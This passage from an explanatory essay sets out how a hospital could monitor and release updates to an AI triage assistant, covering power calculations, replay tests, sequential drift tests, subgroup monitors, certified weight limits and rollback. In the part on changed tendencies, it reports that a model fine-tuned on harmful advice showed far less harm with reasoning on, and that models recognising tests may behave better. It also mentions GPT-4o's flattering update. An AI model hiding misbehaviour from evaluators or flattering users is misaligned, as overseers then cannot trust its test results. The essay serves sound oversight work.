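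The hospital wants a test that detects a real doubling 80% of the time and raises a false alarm only 5% of the time. For this, the true difference between the two rates has to be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 keep chance differences from triggering the test, and the other 0.84 let a real difference get past that mark four times in five. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of calls needed for each version is

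*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000. At 500 calls a day, the triage line would need about 470 days to receive that many calls. A developer on a five-hour cycle would ship about 2,260 versions in that time, and each would advise on only about 104 calls. If the developer kept one bad version in service for all 470 days, about 47 people would be injured instead of 24 before the hospital had enough evidence.

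When a small rate doubles, *n* is roughly 23.5 divided by the original rate, so the hospital can detect the change much sooner if the event is more common. A test set can include many dangerous situations that are rare in real use. If a new version misses 10% of emergencies instead of 5%, the developer needs about 430 emergency calls to detect the difference, and the change plan already sets aside 1,000.

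Near misses are also more common than injuries. On the triage line, a near miss is dangerous advice that a nurse catches, like the advice about the dizzy woman. If there are 20 near misses for every injury, the hospital could detect a doubling after about 11,700 calls, or 23 days. But if nurses start checking the advice less, near misses will fall while injuries rise.

Updating less often gives each version more calls. Even a quarterly release gets only 45,000 calls at one hospital, but ten hospitals using the same version would reach 235,000 in 47 days. Reaching 235,000 within five hours would take about 2,260 hospitals.

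*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proposes measures of how well a monitor works, including detection delay (the time from the start of the drift to the first alarm) and recovery time (how long the service takes to return to a safe level of error). If the alarm comes three days after the drift starts and the hospital needs two more to fix the problem, the faulty service will have handled 2,500 calls.

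### Replaying old calls

The simplest check is to run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past calls. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests on which the decision changes:

*D* = P( *g*(old)(*x*) ≠ *g*(new)(*x*) )

Here *g*(*x*) is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. On the triage line, it could be the level of urgency. If an update changes that level on 12 of 1,000 calls, a doctor can read all 12 before the release. Some of the changes may be improvements. The developer should also compare the new version with the original, because small losses can add up over successive updates (bio-creep).

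Abbas and colleagues point out that this measure misses changes within the same type of outcome. Both versions might send a man with chest pain to the emergency department, but the new one might no longer warn him against driving himself. A fixed set also can't represent calls that have only recently become common, so they recommend a second set of fresh cases.

Some decisions will also change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so the hospital should first compare repeated runs of the current version on the same cases.

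A model's score on its latest task can also miss damage to what it learned earlier. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion weights each on central-bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic. After the second stage, Gemma 3 1B scored 66.3% on science questions, slightly better than before, but its score on central-bank statements had fallen by about 24 points.

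They also measured the KL divergence between each version's next-token probabilities and the original model's on a fixed reference set. This doesn't require correct answers, so a hospital could use it while still waiting for discharge letters. After the first stage, Gemma's score on the task it had just learned had risen by 33 points, but its divergence was 3.0, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models. Gemma later lost the most accuracy of the three.

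But a large divergence doesn't always mean harm. After the arithmetic stage, Qwen's divergence rose from 0.37 to 3.27, while its average accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 59.1%. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.68 across both task orders, but only −0.29 in the reverse order, which could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues say the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervening. A hospital could use it to decide when to investigate, but not to trigger an automatic rollback.

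### A calibrated test for changed tendencies

The safety training that updates erode needs its own test because ordinary calls rarely involve it. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares such a test to a laboratory scale. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice and then weighs objects of known mass.

To measure how much results vary by chance, Kaplan asked each model the same questions in two separate rounds. On questions about whether a model would seek resources or powers it didn't need, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about three percentage points between rounds, so smaller changes would be hard to distinguish from noise. To test whether the questions could detect known differences in training, Kaplan used the copies trained on different shares of harmful medical advice.

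With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change the test could detect was about three points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Extra wordings help less, because a model that answers one wording of a question badly tends to answer the others badly too. With a separate set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a hospital using a similar set could easily miss a moderate drop in refusals. When the test finds no change, Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change it could have missed.

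The most worrying result came from Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. After training on 75% harmful data, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on, but to 42% with reasoning off. In a related experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to remove most of the visible drift. So if a hospital tested the assistant with reasoning on and then switched it off to save nurses time, the test would badly understate how often the assistant gave them harmful answers.

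Readings of the models' internal activity rose with the share of harmful data. However, training on correct advice alone also shifted them, so a shift in the readings isn't enough to distinguish harm from ordinary learning. Kaplan recommends training two copies, one with the questionable data and one without. The triage developer could train one copy on the month's log and the other on the same number of doctor-approved calls, then give both the same test. These results come from two small models and from questions that plainly looked like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in service.

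### Monitors for small groups

An average over all calls can hide harm to a small group. In the earlier example, 5% of calls are about infants, and the assistant errs on 10% of those. If that rate doubles, the overall error rate rises only from 2.4% to 2.9%. Detecting the overall rise takes about 16,200 calls, or 32 days. Detecting the doubling among infants takes only 196 infant calls, or eight days, provided that doctors review every infant call.

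*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found that common drift detectors detect a change in a subgroup only when the subgroup makes up a large fraction of the data. *DriftGuard*, a system for moderating toxic comments (not the memory tool of the same name mentioned earlier), therefore has separate monitors for general changes in the text, harm related to people's identities, and harmful content the model has probably missed. The last two monitors found risks that the first missed. When the system then retrained its model mainly on such cases, the share of toxic comments it caught in a new dataset rose from 71% to 85%.

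On the triage line, this would mean separate monitors for infants, callers who need an interpreter, and calls in which the assistant advised staying at home despite a warning sign. If the hospital monitors 20 groups with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect about one false alarm per round. A stricter threshold for each group would reduce false alarms but slow detection.

Medical researchers have tried to catch harmful drift with a simple tool called a CUSUM chart. It adds up how far a measure falls below its target, ignoring small shortfalls, and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one to track the sensitivity of a cancer detector over 200 simulated batches. Halfway through, the researchers added more patients from groups on which the detector did poorly, including women aged 80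 or over, and the chart showed a lasting drop. The triage line would need to wait for discharge letters to show which callers had emergencies before it could update such a chart.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Staff will naturally look at a monitor every day, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. Running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance keeps rising with further checks. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix checked their tests repeatedly because they wanted to catch faulty software early.

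Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test whose false-alarm limit holds no matter how often anyone checks it. Before deployment, it calculates an upper bound *U* on the model's error rate. After deployment, it keeps updating a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average error rate so far, and it raises an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

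where ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate. If the true average never rises by more than ε, the chance of any false alarm, ever, is at most a limit the hospital chooses. The test also ignores harmless changes, such as a rise in influenza calls that the assistant handles well.

The test can be slow to detect harmful drift because it needs correct answers for at least some calls, and these may arrive late. It also uses the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record can mask a recent problem. Suppose the error rate is 2.4% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%. The average won't pass 4% for another 27 days, even if the hospital knows the correct answer to every call. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time, so that earlier results don't dilute recent errors. Small increases still take longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward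 confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay depends inversely on how much the error rate has risen.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for correct answers by combining a few human labels with many from another model. Suppose the other model finds errors in 3% of the calls that doctors haven't labelled. On the calls that doctors have labelled, it finds errors in 2%, but the doctors find them in 5%. Adding this three-point difference to the 3% gives an estimated error rate of 6%.

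Zhang and colleagues tested a small language model on questions that became harder at step 200, and its average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers, so the 220 steps between the violation and the alarm covered 3,520 answers, or a week of triage calls. The test accepted a false-alarm risk of up to 25%, and a hospital that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer for a real one.

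With online updating, the monitor also has to work on a model that keeps changing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to cover the average error across a series of versions. The triage developer would therefore learn from an alarm that something had gone wrong, but not which version was responsible.

They also made a version that uses the model's own uncertainty instead of labels after deployment. It assumes, roughly, that uncertainty remains a good guide to which answers are wrong. An assistant that confidently mistook heart attacks for indigestion could violate that assumption. In an image test by Zhang and colleagues, this version never raised an alarm, although the error rate had passed the limit.

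### Certified limits on updates

A developer could try to prove in advance that an update can't cause too much harm, instead of detecting the harm afterwards. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate a lower and an upper limit for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its limits, the model's accuracy on an earlier task stays above a chosen minimum. If training pushes a weight past a limit, the software moves it back to that limit, so the guarantee holds whatever data the developer trains on.

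Suppose a tiny model adds two weights, 0.9 for dizziness and 0.8 for slurred speech, and sends the caller to hospital if the total is above 1. If each weight may move by up to 0.3, the lowest possible total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the model is still guaranteed to send a caller with both symptoms to hospital. If each may move by up to 0.4, the total could be as low as 0.9, and the guarantee no longer holds. For a real network, the software calculates such ranges through every layer.

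The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the earlier task, and that the measure has a fixed range, as accuracy does. It must also allow a margin for the limited number of test cases, usually √(ln 20 / (2*N*)) for *N* cases and a 5% chance of error. For the triage line's 1,000 emergencies, this is 3.9 percentage points. An assistant that recognised 95% of them could have a certified sensitivity of only about 91%, even before an update changed any weights, which is below the 93% that the change plan requires. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,700 emergencies, or 187 days of calls. If the callers or guidelines changed in the meantime, the certificate would apply only to the old cases.

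Network size is an even greater obstacle. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights only in a very small network that recognised handwritten digits. For a larger image model and for language models, they kept the main network fixed and certified only a small classifier on top of it. The calculated ranges widen as networks get deeper and wider, until the early layers can hardly change. This method cannot currently certify an update to a triage assistant's full weights, but the hospital could use it for a small separate classifier that reads an embedding of the nurse's summary and warns of a possible stroke.

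### A release procedure for the triage line

The hospital can combine these tools by increasing the number of callers at risk as its evidence improves:

| Stage | Calls using the new advice | Length | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | A few days | Sealed emergencies, changed decisions, and refusals with reasoning on and off |
| Silent trial | None | Two weeks | Doctors read every call on which the versions disagree |
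| Small share | 5% | Two weeks | Stop at the third missed emergency |
| Larger share | 25% | Two weeks | Sequential tests, including separate ones for small groups |
| Full service | 100% | Until the next release | The same monitors, with the old version ready |

In the silent trial, both versions process each call, but nurses see only the old version's advice. If the two disagree on 2% of calls, doctors will have ten a day to read. Reading only these calls would miss errors that both versions make, so the doctors should also review some randomly chosen calls.

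Software companies call the next stage a canary test. The hospital randomly assigns 25 calls a day to the new version and compares them with the rest. In two weeks the new version handles 350 calls, about 14 of them emergencies. If its sensitivity is 95%, it has only a 3% chance of missing three or more emergencies, so the stop rule rarely ends a good trial. If its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the rule stops the trial 84% of the time. At 90%, it does so only 16% of the time, although the new version misses twice as many emergencies as at 95%. This stage can therefore catch only large failures, and the hospital has to rely on the replay for smaller ones.

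The hospital can also count nurses' corrections as a check, since they arrive before the discharge letters. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives tests for comparing such counts continuously, so a company can end a bad trial as early as possible. The hospital should pause the trial if corrections rise suddenly, but it shouldn't shorten the trial because they fall, since GPT-4o's flattering update also did well with users. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found that adjusting for other known factors made canary tests faster. The hospital could adjust for the caller's age and the time of day.

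Averages can mislead here too, because a new version can leave the average waiting time unchanged but make more users wait a very long time. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix therefore compare the whole distribution. If the triage assistant took a minute to answer one call in 100, the average would hardly change, but a nurse might give up on it during a complicated emergency. Their method also caps the length of a trial by letting it end once any remaining difference must be too small to matter.

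Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on severe harm should hold for every affected group, and that lower cost or greater usefulness shouldn't excuse a system that exceeds them. The hospital should therefore stop the release if the new version is clearly worse for infants, even if it is better on average.

The procedure takes more than six weeks, which fits a quarterly schedule but not a five-hour one. The hospital could shorten the procedure for changes to wording.

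### What rollback cannot reverse

For a rollback to work, the hospital has to restore everything that shaped the advice, including the prompt, the notes, the search index and the alarm thresholds. If it restores only the weights, it may create a combination that nobody has tested. It should practise the rollback before each release and let night staff carry it out without waiting for a manager.

The hospital can't apply the stop rule until somebody knows about the missed emergencies. If the discharge letters take three days, the new version will advise another 75 callers after the third miss. Some callers will still be following its advice when the hospital switches back. As with a bad note, the hospital has to find them and call them back, starting with the most recent.

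The nurses' habits may have changed as well. If the new version always asked about slurred speech, they may have stopped asking on their own, and the old version won't remind them. When the hospital returns to the old version, it should tell the nurses what that version leaves out. It should also keep their reactions to the withdrawn version out of training until doctors have reviewed them.

Finally, an old version can become unsafe while in storage. If the head-injury guideline has changed since the last release, rolling back will restore the outdated advice, so the hospital will also have to switch the assistant off for head-injury calls.
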